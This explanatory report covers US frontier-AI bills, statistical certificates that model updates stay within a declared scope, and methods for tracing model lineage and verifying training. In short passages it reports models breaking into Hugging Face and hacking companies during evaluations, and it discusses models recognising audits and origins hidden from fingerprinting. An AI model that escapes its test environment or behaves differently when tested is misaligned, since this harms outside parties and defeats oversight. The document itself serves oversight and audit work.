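The June draft is the closest to state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as requiring a report on a new model or one with a "substantial modification", largely as state law does. The American AI Security Act would require a second review, rather than a second report, after a substantial modification. What counts as substantial therefore matters more under that bill, since a developer that can publish a report in a day may have to wait weeks for a review.

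Which models the FRONTIER Act covers, as introduced in July, depends partly on the phrase "substantial modification". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification".

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later runs two rounds of reinforcement learning with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each. If both rounds count as substantial, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the model is a frontier model. If only one counts, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵ and it isn't, even though the weights are the same.

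The difference matters because the duties are considerable. Under the July version, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer above the line would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The dispute would not arise if every round of later training counted toward the total, as in California.

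Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers an updated model may depend on whether the update counts as the same model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the act's two tests, which are the computing cost of training and the operator's revenue from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year. If Fable 5.1 counts as a continuation of Fable 5, the revenue carries over, and Anthropic could be covered at once. If it counts as a new system, it might not be covered for its first year, when people know least about it. Developers would then have a reason to describe an update as a new model, whereas Sacks's rule gives them the opposite incentive.

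### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, which comes closest to a conventional license, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would also require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems.

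Under a rule like this, the meaning of "release" matters as much as the meaning of "model". If each new checkpoint that reaches users is a release, Cursor would need an approval every five hours. If only a new product name counts as a release, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have needed no approval. The law or the regulator would have to choose a definition in between. One option is to approve a model together with a list of permitted changes, as the FDA does for medical devices. Another is to require approval for any version that scores above a fixed threshold for the first time.

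The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Embedded evaluators could deal with one of the problems AISI had, because they would be present when a new checkpoint appeared and could make sure they were testing the version about to ship.

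The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most triggers apply to one update at a time, but a limit on growth would apply to successive updates together. Suppose CAISI allowed a rise of 15 percentage points per quarter on a set of hacking tasks. A model that went from 30% to 40% and then to 50% in two monthly updates would break the limit at the second update, although each added only 10 points.

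CAISI would face the same measurement problems that AISI had with Mythos Preview. If it enforced a growth limit based on ten attempts per version, it would often penalize developers for chance variation in the results.

Most of the act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. If Anthropic kept up its average pace from June to September 2026, it would put out about 20 more releases over those 18 months. Hashim calls the delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would give CAISI time to write standards, but its first standards would have to fit models several versions newer than those it had studied.

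### Federal definitions and state ones

None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Of the earlier proposals, the June House draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. A Senate draft, reported by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government power to block releases.

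If a federal floor passes, a developer might have to apply a regulator's definition of a substantial modification alongside the one it wrote for California. An update could then need a federal test but no state report, or the reverse. A company could reduce this burden by using the stricter definition for both. The risk is that companies might instead rewrite their state criteria to match the federal definition, even if it is looser.

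The wording of the bills may change. They lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

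### Models that never leave the company

A trigger based on release misses models that a developer uses only internally. Government access under Executive Order 14409 comes before a planned release to partners, so a model with no planned release has no access date. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments.

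The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal deployment. For Mythos Preview, the government would have had to test the model before February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using early versions widely. But Anthropic kept training the model after that date, and its staff used more than one version. If each new internal version needed its own test, the evaluators would be testing almost continuously. If only the first version needed one, they would have learned little about the version Anthropic later released.

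Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the act might not have applied to that incident. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. The break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

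A rule requiring tests before internal use might not have prevented it either, because the models escaped during a test. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for the evaluation, which is a common way to measure what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A law that required more testing of updates would also need rules about where developers run the tests.

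## Testing whether an update stayed within its declared scope

FDA change plans and the EU's exception for planned changes both let a company declare an update in advance. Someone then has to check that the update changed what the company declared and nothing else. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this and reports that ordinary updates usually fail it.

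### Declared scope and leakage

Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update is meant to affect. Usama and Qadir call this declared scope a "declared change envelope". It can be a rule (such as all medical questions), a description in words that a fixed AI judge applies to each input, or a score with a fixed cut-off. The developer publishes a hash of the specification so that the developer can't redraw the scope later to fit whatever changed.

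After training, the developer sends the same inputs to the old and new models and records where their decisions differ. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the decision changed:

λ = P( d_old(x) ≠ d_new(x) | x is outside E )

Here x is an input from the model's normal traffic, E is the declared scope and d is a model's decision. In most of the experiments, d is the letter the model picks on a multiple-choice question.

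Suppose a medical update is tested on 10,000 inputs, of which 2,000 are medical. It changes the model's decisions on 440 of the medical inputs and 800 of the others. Leakage is the share of non-medical inputs whose decisions changed, which is 800 out of 8,000, or 10%. Only about a third of the changes fell within the declared scope. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what the researchers measured for a real medical update.

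A developer could get zero leakage by declaring every input to be in scope. Usama and Qadir therefore report the size of the scope alongside the leakage, and a regulator could set a limit on both.

The test can use ordinary traffic, without labels (correct answers supplied by someone who knows them). An evaluator needs labels to find out whether a new model is better, but can see whether two models answered differently just by comparing their answers.

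Comparing answers also reveals changes that don't show up in average accuracy. The medical update raised accuracy outside its scope by only 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, and the switches in each direction mostly canceled out. The drawback is that this method also counts beneficial changes outside the scope as leakage, which the researchers accept by design.

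A limit on total change would not work as well. One of the paper's updates had a scope covering 8.9% of traffic and changed 23.7% of the decisions in it. Even if it had changed nothing outside that scope, it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit would have rejected it.

### The sequential test, step by step

Suppose a regulator allows 5% leakage and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying an update that leaks more. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and goes through inputs outside the scope one at a time:

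1. If the two models make the same decision, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042.
2. If they make different decisions, the auditor multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2.
3. If the score reaches 20, the auditor certifies the update and stops.

The factors compare two guesses about the true leakage, 1% and 5%. An unchanged decision is slightly more likely at 1% leakage, so it raises the score a little. A changed decision is only a fifth as likely at 1% leakage as at 5%, so it lowers the score sharply.

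If leakage is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. With more leakage, the average factor is below 1. In both cases, a result Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that the score reaches 20 to at most one in 20, however long the auditor continues.

An update that changes no decisions outside its scope passes after 73 inputs. Each changed decision outside the scope requires about 39 more unchanged ones, so an update with three such changes would need about 193 inputs to pass.

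The guess of 1% is a weakness because an update that leaked 3% would probably never pass, even though 3% is within the limit. Usama and Qadir therefore split the starting score among ten guesses, putting half on zero leakage and the rest on nine values below the limit. With a limit of 2%, an update that changes nothing outside its scope then passes after 172 inputs, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149. An update that leaks 1% typically needs about 1,070 inputs.

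They also use a confidence sequence, which gives a running upper limit on the leakage. It can certify any tolerance, including one the auditor picks afterwards, but it needs 451 inputs in the first of the same two cases and about 2,340 in the second.

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the auditor fixes the number of inputs in advance and checks the result once. In a simulation, an auditor who recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every five inputs, and stopped when it looked good, wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit. With the sequential test, the figure was 3.3%. Even with that test, a developer who audits several candidates and ships the best has to divide the permitted error among them. The researchers did this, and made their one-sided test stricter still because their published hashes had not recorded the tolerance.

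### How much ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir tested six openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The inputs came from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains.

The researchers trained four main updates. Two taught the model to answer medical and legal questions, a third taught it a company policy of filing science and technology news under business, and the last inserted 400 false facts. Most of the training used LoRA, a common kind of adapter. They also tried fine-tuning every weight, preference training (in which a model learns to favor one answer over another), two kinds of reinforcement learning, and two methods that write facts directly into the weights.

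Even an unchanged model doesn't always make the same decision on the same input. Servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change a decision when two options are almost tied. Running the same model with different batches changed 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions, so the test can't certify that leakage is below this noise floor.

The table gives leakage, in percent, for two of the updates. "Anchored" refers to a remedy described below, which the researchers applied more strongly to the smallest model.

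| Model | Noise floor | Medical, ordinary LoRA | Medical, anchored | News policy, ordinary LoRA | News policy, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.8 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.9 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.4 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
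| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 1.7 |

No ordinary LoRA update qualified for a certificate, even at 5%. Full fine-tuning could be much worse. At the highest learning rate, the policy update changed 71% of Llama's out-of-scope decisions.

The policy update leaked so much partly because of a flaw in the training data. In the news questions, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" was always option D. The models learned to prefer the letter C, and more than 80% of their out-of-scope changes were to C. Shuffling the options cut leakage to 7.9% on the 7-billion Qwen model and 11.4% on Llama. These rates are still high, but they are a fairer estimate of what such an update does.

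Developers can't easily fix the problem by declaring a wider scope. A judge that knew only the update's purpose did about as well as chance at predicting which decisions outside the declared scope would change. A short pilot run of the same training predicted these changes well in most cases, but the developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic in scope to keep leakage at 5%.

Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed how far an update shifted the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options outside the scope. The researchers measure the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new probabilities are identical. A decision can flip only if

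KL ≥ g² / 2

where g is the gap between the old model's two most likely options. If the old model gave them 60% and 40%, a KL of 0.02 could be enough. At 90% and 10%, the update would need a shift at least 16 times as large.

Anchoring uses this relationship. During training, the developer penalizes the new model for moving away from the old one's probabilities on a set of other prompts, which again don't need correct answers. All six anchored medical, legal and policy updates on the 7-billion Qwen and 8-billion Llama models received 5% certificates after 200 to 1,750 inputs. Another 12 of 13 candidates that used other training methods or model sizes also received them, on questions the team had held back until the end.

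Anchoring kept the large policy change but reduced Qwen's small medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It didn't work reliably on Mistral, and it needed a very low learning rate with full fine-tuning.

The certificate covers one trained model, so a developer who retrains with the same method needs a new one. Two reinforcement learning runs on the policy task differed only in their random seed, but one leaked 19.7% and the other 8.6%. Choi and colleagues found similarly uneven runs.

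### Adding up a model's lifetime

Usama and Qadir show that the certificates for single updates can be added together. After T updates, let ℓ₁ to ℓ_T be the share of all traffic on which each update changed a decision outside its own scope. Then

P( first and latest models differ on x, and x is outside every declared scope ) ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

The proof is that if the first and latest models disagree on an input, at least one update between them must have changed the decision. If the input was outside every update's declared scope, that change counted as leakage for the update that made it.

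Suppose a developer ships one update a month, each certified for at most 2% leakage. After a year, the latest model differs from the first on at most 12 × 2% = 24% of inputs outside the declared scopes. After five years the bound is 120%, so it no longer limits the change. With 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, which would take about four days at Composer's rate of one update every five hours.

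Each certificate also has a chance of being wrong, and these chances add up too. The researchers allow a 3.0% chance of error for the first update, 0.76% for the second, and about 0.02% for the twelfth. These shares shrink fast enough that the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. Smaller shares require longer audits. With a 2% limit, an audit that found no changes would need about 480 inputs for the first update and about 755 for the twelfth.

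The bound is usually pessimistic, because different updates often alter the same near-tied decisions. The team applied its four updates to one model in sequence, with anchoring:

| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drift after four updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Upper bound from comparing the first and last models directly | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Upper bound from adding four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |

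Without anchoring, the measured drifts were 19.0% and 41.1%. A licensing office that still has the approved model should therefore compare it directly with the latest one, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, and add up certificates only when a direct comparison isn't possible.

The lifetime bound also covers less as updates accumulate, because it excludes every input in any update's declared scope. The four scopes here together covered about 40% of the traffic, so after those updates the bound applied only to the remaining 60%.

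The auditor also needs fresh inputs for each audit. If a developer uses an audit to decide which model to ship and then trains the next model from the shipped one, the next model depends on that audit's results. Reusing the same inputs would make the certificate too optimistic, unless the auditor applied a much stricter standard.

### Whether two models differ, and whether the new one is better

Model equality testing asks only whether two models are the same. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from a model they trust and from a company's online service, and test whether both sets could come from the same source. According to *DiFR* (2025), they score the similarity of two answers by how many characters or tokens match in the same positions. They then compare the average similarity within each set with the average between the sets:

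difference = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

Suppose answers within set A and within set B each have an average similarity of 0.8, and answers from different sets average 0.7. Adding the two within-set averages and subtracting twice the cross-set average gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. If both sets came from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

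An outsider can run this test without access to the weights, which are needed to compute a hash, so it could show that a provider had quietly replaced an approved model. It doesn't help judge a declared update, because every useful update makes the new model differ from the approved one.

Balachandran's *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) comes closer to testing declared scope. If two models disagree on 1% of inputs, an auditor knows without any labels that the new one is at most one percentage point less accurate. When the models disagree more often, the auditor needs labels, but only for the inputs on which they disagree. The method suits small maintenance updates.

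Sunaryono tested an acceptance gate that chooses an update on one part of the data and judges it on another. This addresses a third question, whether an update that looks better really is better. The gate needs only labels the developer already has. It rotates the judging data among three parts, so the developer doesn't have to reserve one part only for judging.

A regulator would need both tests, because an update can pass one and fail the other. A medical update could improve a model's medical answers and pass the gate, but fail the scope test because it changed a tenth of the model's decisions on other subjects. An update that did nothing would pass the scope test and fail the gate. Usama and Qadir acknowledge that three of their certificates on the set-aside questions cover medical updates whose benefit they couldn't confirm.

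### Which old test results still count

Repeating every evaluation after every update would be expensive, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) argues that it is often unnecessary. The paper treats the case for using an AI system as a chain of links, each with its own evidence. After an update, evaluators need to recheck only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changed.

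His example is a hypothetical law firm that uses an AI system to draft memos, which its lawyers then check. Before the test, two lawyers list the legal authorities each memo must cite. If the firm later replaces the model, it needs new drafts and new scores, but it can keep the test requests, the lists of authorities and the scoring rules, which are probably the most expensive part. If the firm changes only the instructions for checking memos, the scores of the unchecked drafts should still hold, but it has to test the checking again.

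Reynolds recommends replacing some test questions over time, since old ones lose their value if a developer has trained on them. He would also base the amount of retesting on the stakes and on how much the firm can find out about the change. If a provider won't freeze a model or explain an update, he thinks the firm should limit what it uses the model for.

A leakage certificate would probably do little to help a firm keep its old scores after an update. In Reynolds's invented results, one of the 200 checked memos has a serious defect, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.35%. The firm tolerates 3%, so even if the certificate worked for memos, an update could change at most 0.65% of them before the firm had to test again. For comparison, running the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice changed 0.7% of its multiple-choice decisions.

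### What a small average can hide

A low leakage rate doesn't rule out a dangerous change, because the rate is averaged over all traffic and the change may affect very little of it. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks the fictional Heron for help with nerve agents, and an update makes it answer all of them. Leakage would be 0.01%, which is 1/500 of a 5% limit.

Usama and Qadir found a milder real case, in which an anchored update that inserted false facts leaked 2.8% overall and received a 5% certificate. But it changed 30% of the answers to closely related questions, which asked for the same kind of fact about other subjects. They say anyone relying on such certificates should declare the groups of inputs that matter and certify each one separately.

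For Heron, that would mean collecting nerve-agent requests and setting a much lower limit for them. If the limit were 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests without a single change. An unmodified Heron would probably fail this test because of the noise floor. Rerunning an unchanged model on 720 unsafe prompts changed 0.3% to 1.0% of its refusals. It would be better to count how often the new Heron gives dangerous help than to require that it never differ from the old one.

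Dangerous abilities can also appear inside the declared scope. If Heron's developer declares security tasks as the scope and Heron learns to break into networks, leakage may be zero. Usama and Qadir say the main risk is people "reading 'certified' as 'safe'". They state that a certificate doesn't show that changes within the scope are correct.

### Prompts that miss the hazard, and models that recognize a test

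The certificate applies only to inputs like those in the audit. If some kind of input is five times as common in real use as in the audit, the share of traffic with leaked changes could be up to five times as high. This calculation is useless against an attacker who searches for the one prompt that now works. Usama and Qadir list the dependence on sampled traffic as a limitation, and they didn't test how the certificates hold up as real use changes. Reynolds also accepts that evaluators can fail to anticipate an important difference and that rare harms may be impractical to measure directly.

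A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as in the CodeBot story. Usama and Qadir don't list this among their method's limitations. The method does offer one defense, because an auditor can send the new model copies of live requests without using its answers, and these requests don't look like a test. But the experiments used standard benchmark questions in a fixed format, which a model could easily recognize.

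Anchoring worsens this concern because it trains the new model to agree with the old one in the same format that the auditor uses, so the result can mislead even if nobody intends to deceive. The anchored medical update on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 3.3% of multiple-choice decisions outside its scope, but 20% of short written answers to factual questions, where the noise floor was about 5%. The researchers reply that anchor prompts have to match the format of the traffic the developer wants to protect. They also checked the models' written answers to the multiple-choice questions, and all six anchored updates passed at 5% on at least one of their two tests.

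The method failed on open-ended chat. Rerunning the same model with different batches changed the substance of 21% of replies from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 11% from Llama, as judged by another AI model. The method certified no update at 5% or even 10%. A test of this kind therefore couldn't have certified the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The researchers suggest making models' calculations independent of the batch, measuring only the change beyond the noise, or comparing only a summary of the decision in each reply.

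Usama and Qadir tested only small updates, with at most a few thousand training examples each. They note that their results don't cover large rounds of post-training or reinforcement learning from users' conversations, which produce most of the updates a licensing office would see.

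## Tracing which models descend from which

To check what an update changed, an auditor has to compare the updated model with the one it started from. A company that updates its own product knows which model that was. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them further and release the result under a new name, without having to record where it came from. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, relies on voluntary records of which models others were built from.

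Descent matters for safety because models can inherit flaws from their parents, but not from their descendants. According to research cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attack prompts developed against a model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models do. If researchers found a way past the refusals of the fictional model Heron, an office with a list of Heron's descendants would know which models to test next.

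### Family trees on Hugging Face

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models on the site. Many are derived from others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the family links that developers had declared by February 3, 2026. Their network contains 685,139 models:

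| Type | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Compressed versions | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

The types must overlap, because they add up to more than the total. Adapters are now the largest group, but in July 2025 *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, 2025) put fine-tunes at half of the links and adapters at a third.

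Model family trees vary a lot in shape. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes one that starts with an IBM model and has 147 members over five generations. Only two of the IBM model's eighteen children had children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, and a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Conditions of use can also get lost. In about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, the derived model had a different copyright license, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. Google's Gemma license, for instance, forbids certain uses, but when a model derived from a Gemma-licensed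 parent has a different license, it is most often one without such limits. A condition that a regulator attached to the parent could disappear in the same way.

### Missing and wrong parents

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about storing models more efficiently, found usable information about the parent for only 25.8% of 2,751,212 models in March 2026. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Few of the models without it can be originals, since the team counted 99.6% of the models on the site in 2025 as fine-tuned from others. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) had found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent, so record-keeping doesn't seem to have improved.

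A declared parent can also be wrong, because users copy the information from other models or edit it. None of these counts measures how often that happens. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares the two places where a developer can name the parent, the configuration file and the README, and reports no contradictions where both exist. This is only weak evidence that the declared parents are correct, since the same mistake could easily appear in both.

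*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that picks model names out of the text of a model card. The program found the declared base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, nearly matching a method that learned from the whole network of links. In the other cases, someone has to examine the model itself.

### Matching files by hash

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the models in them are closely related or unrelated. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash.

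Lan and colleagues compute a separate hash for each tensor, a block of weights such as the matrix in one layer. Suppose a developer fine-tunes only the last 4 layers of a 32-layer model. The hash of the whole file no longer matches the parent's, but the tensor hashes in the other 28 layers still match, which is very strong evidence of a shared origin. The method fails when training changes every tensor, as full fine-tuning usually does.

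### Comparing weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can subtract one from the other. The difference is especially revealing if the developer used an adapter. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter doesn't store a separate change for each weight. It stores two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), whose product is the change:

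W_child = W_parent + B × A

The thin matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix. When the developer merges the adapter into the model, nearly all of the matrix's 16.8 million weights can change, which also changes the model's hash. But subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's gives B × A, which has rank at most 16 because every row is a combination of the same 16 rows of A. The difference between two unrelated matrices of this size would almost certainly have rank 4,096. Stored weights are rounded, so the examiner would see 16 strong patterns and some faint noise.

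The rank of the difference between two models doesn't always show how they are related, though. If two developers each merged a rank-16 adapter into the same parent, their models would differ by a matrix of rank at most 32. The same limit applies to a model and its grandparent after two successive rank-16 adapters, so an examiner couldn't tell from rank alone whether two models were siblings or grandparent and grandchild. Rank also doesn't show which model came first, because subtracting the child from the parent gives the same rank as subtracting the parent from the child.

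Full fine-tuning doesn't leave such a neat pattern, but it often changes the weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares weights sampled from the same positions in two models, along with statistics such as the spread of weights in each layer. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. A copy of a Mistral model compressed to 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against its original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Compressing a model therefore changes its hash, but the comparison can still identify its parent.

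Two independent developers tested their own tool on models whose makers had documented the parentage. It picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and reported no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the test was small, and with so few pairs the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 2.8%.

The tool failed to match SOLAR 10.7B to its parent because SOLAR's makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool couldn't align the two models' layers. It also misclassified one lightly fine-tuned model as a compressed copy. Someone could hide a model's origin from most of the tool's comparisons by rearranging the model's weights without changing its behavior. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score that stays stable under such rearrangement, but the score doesn't show which of two related models came first.

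A high similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun it. A licensing office could avoid this problem by keeping its own copies of the weights it approves.

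### Which of two relatives came first

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, infer which of two models descends from the other by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose each model has only two weights, so it can be plotted as a point. The parent is at (0, 0), one fine-tuned child is at (3, 0), and a second child, the witness, is at (0, 4). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness have a cosine of 0.6, because moving toward either one means undoing the first child's training. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

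For real models, let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the second's. The parent's score is ρ, and the first child's score is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

which is higher than the parent's score whenever ρ is less than λ/2. The example has ρ = 0 and λ = 3/4. The method can therefore go wrong when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when both changed in similar ways.

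In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, the average score was 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children. With a single witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of known parent-child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. The researchers took the correct answers from links declared on Hugging Face, so any errors in those links would affect these figures. The method was less accurate at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers did not test it against deliberate tampering.

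Li and colleagues then trained five chains of models, each with three successive rounds of fine-tuning, and recovered the correct order in all five. An office that found several undated checkpoints on a developer's servers would also need to put them in order, although real chains are much longer.

### Testing descent from answers alone

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works when an examiner can only send a model questions, as is sometimes the case. The examiner gives the same prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated models. Fine-tuned models still behave much like their parent, so the child should agree with its parent more often than with any of the others. If the child gives the same next word as the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model matches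 the child on only 410, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When Li and colleagues reran this test on their own collection of models, it found 146 of the 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

That error rate is low enough to check whether a model descends from one suspected parent, but too high to search for an unknown parent. At one false match per 2,400 comparisons, an office that compared a model of unknown origin with all 61,386 base models in the network described by Wei and colleagues would get about 26 false matches along with the true one. It would need to narrow the list first or use other evidence to choose among the matches.

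The test also can't tell a parent from a child, since agreement between two models is symmetric. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* suggests using the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training data, and its children should inherit that increase. Data used later to train a child should not have this effect on the parent. The examiner would need the training data and these probabilities, which an online service may not reveal.

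### Fingerprints planted in advance

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it a fingerprint by training it to give a particular reply to a strange prompt that nobody else would think of, such as "marmalade" in reply to "What does Tuesday's harbor weigh?" If someone else's model later gives the same reply, it almost certainly descends from the marked one. A developer that planted a new fingerprint in each release would also leave a rough record of their order, because a descendant would carry only the fingerprints that existed when it branched off.

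A fingerprint is of little use once the developer reveals it in a dispute, so developers need many. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably less useful, and the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and other colleagues showed that a determined company could evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping its model useful. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to expose a company that copies a model carelessly than one that tries to hide the theft.

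### Checkpoints that nobody outside sees

Horwitz and colleagues point out that companies and laboratories keep many more models private than they publish. Outsiders can't compare weights they don't have. They could compare the answers of Cursor's Composer with those of Kimi K2.5, the open model it comes from, but they could include Cursor's earlier checkpoints only if they had saved those checkpoints' answers at the time. The European Commission would face a similar obstacle in determining whether OpenAI's internal research model shares a pre-training run with its products.

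The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such claims in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His aim was to let governments verify that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. Software built into the chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in a form that inspectors could check later. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

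Inspectors could detect a hidden training run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and a developer uses 1,000 of them for a hidden run. If each of those 1,000 chips records a snapshot, inspectors who check 29 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one snapshot (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). The developer then has to produce a transcript of the training that produced the snapshot, and the inspectors can rerun parts of it. If they start from one checkpoint, apply the recorded training and arrive at the next checkpoint, they have confirmed that the second descends from the first.

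Training reruns rarely match exactly because machines round numbers slightly differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small deviations, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within them. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They define a "proof of training data" as any method by which a developer can convince an inspector of what data produced a model.

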